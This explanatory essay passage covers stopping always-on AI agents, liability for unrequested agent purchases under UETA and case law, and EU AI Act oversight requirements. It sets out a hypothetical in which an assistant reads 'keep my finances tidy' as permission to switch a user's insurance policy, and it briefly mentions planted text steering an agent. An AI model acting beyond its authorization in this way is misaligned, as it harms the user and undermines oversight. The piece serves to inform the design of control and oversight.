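Ending a run doesn't stop the agent. If Ines ends a run, the worker in Anthropic's guide to always-on agents takes the next event from the inbox. It may also restart the run she ended, because a program that retries unfinished events after a crash may not distinguish a crash from a deliberate stop. Her Friday schedule also stays in place. Any job the assistant has delegated to another agent may continue, and a payment it has scheduled at her bank will still go through.

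A full stop therefore takes several steps, and their order matters:

1. Prevent the worker from starting new runs. Otherwise, ending one run only makes room for the next.
2. Switch off the schedules, self-checks and event notifications, and hold any outgoing messages.
3. End the current runs and the jobs they have delegated, which is only possible if the record lists those jobs.
4. Cancel the agent's credentials and test that they no longer work.
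5. Find out what the agent has already set in motion elsewhere, such as orders and scheduled payments, and cancel what can still be canceled.
6. Go through the waiting events before switching the agent back on.

If an attacker may be steering the agent, canceling its credentials should come first. In other cases, canceling them can do harm because it interrupts work at an arbitrary point. For example, an invoice might be marked as sent in the accounts when the email never went out.

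The last step is easy to forget. If an agent that receives 40 events a day is paused for a week, 280 events will be waiting, and many will be out of date. An agent that works through them in order might ask a publisher to pay a bill that the publisher already paid on Wednesday.

A team should rehearse stopping the agent before it needs to. The team can start a run that delegates a job and sets a timer for ten minutes later, press the stop button, and watch for an hour to see what still runs. More than one person should know how to stop the agent, since it keeps working when its owner is on holiday.

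### Who answers for an act nobody requested

Suppose Ines lives in Massachusetts. One night her assistant, acting on her instruction to "keep my finances tidy," moves her to a cheaper insurance policy that doesn't cover her studio. The insurer's software accepts the application automatically, so no person on either side knows about the contract when it is made.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 American model law, partly answers this. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. *Section 14* of the Massachusetts version allows electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions." Ines therefore can't escape the policy merely by showing that she was asleep.

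Section 14 of UETA removes only one objection to the contract, that no human took part. A document published by the Alaska Legislature explains that UETA isn't a general law of contracts and leaves the ordinary rules of contract unchanged. A court might still have to decide whether the assistant was acting for Ines, whether what she wrote authorized the purchase, and whether a mistake by either side makes the contract invalid.

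One view is that Ines is responsible because she set the trigger. UETA's official comments say that the intention a contract needs comes from how people program and use the machine. They treat an electronic agent as a tool, and someone who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. Holding Ines responsible also makes practical sense because she chose the assistant, benefits from its work, and could have written a narrower instruction. The insurer can't see that instruction and has to be able to rely on an application that arrives from her account. If she could disown what the assistant did at night, she could keep the good bargains and cancel the bad ones.

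The opposing view is that setting a trigger shows only that Ines wanted the assistant to run, not that she agreed to everything it might do. The drafters were writing about software that follows preset programming. They expected agents might one day act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition. Ines couldn't have predicted the new policy from her instruction, and she can't inspect or change how the model interprets "tidy." The company that trained the model and designed its approval steps had far more influence over that. The argument is even stronger if a stranger's planted text caused the purchase, or if the insurer had reason to know something was wrong.

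These views conflict less if we separate whether the contract is binding from who finally bears the loss. The insurer did nothing unusual, so there is a good case for holding Ines to her contract with it. Whether she should bear the whole loss depends on what the assistant's makers promised her. If they told her that it always asks before it buys anything, and it didn't, she may have a claim against them, although the terms she accepted may limit that claim. Her claim would be much weaker if she had switched that protection off herself.

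American courts don't yet seem to have decided a case in which an agent made a purchase nobody requested. The simplest way for a product to avoid such a dispute is to get the user's approval for each purchase. Ortiz reports that ChatGPT's Wallet, which began rolling out to US Plus subscribers on December 2, completes purchases with the user's approval.

Often the agent is set up by a deployer, a company that puts it to work for its staff or customers and usually chooses its triggers, access and instructions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong advice from its website chatbot, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A deployer whose agent contacts customers unasked would seem to have an even weaker excuse, since the customer in that case had at least asked the chatbot a question.

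The developer, which makes the model or the program around it, is in the best position to fix a general fault, such as a model that treats vague instructions as permission to buy things. But the developer knows much less about a particular deployment. If an employer gives an agent access to payroll and tells it to "sort things out," the developer can reasonably argue that the employer is responsible for the result.

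The European Union's AI Act requires supervision to be in place before anything goes wrong. Article 14 applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, and would normally not cover an assistant that sends an illustrator's invoices. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. Other articles require the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

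Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, and it doesn't determine who pays for damage. Having an approval button isn't enough to make oversight effective. Suppose an agent rejects job applicants as their applications arrive, and a recruiter confirms 120 rejections a day at 30 seconds each. The company could show a regulator a human approval for every rejection, but the regulator could fairly ask how many the recruiter had ever overturned and whether 30 seconds was long enough to read an application.
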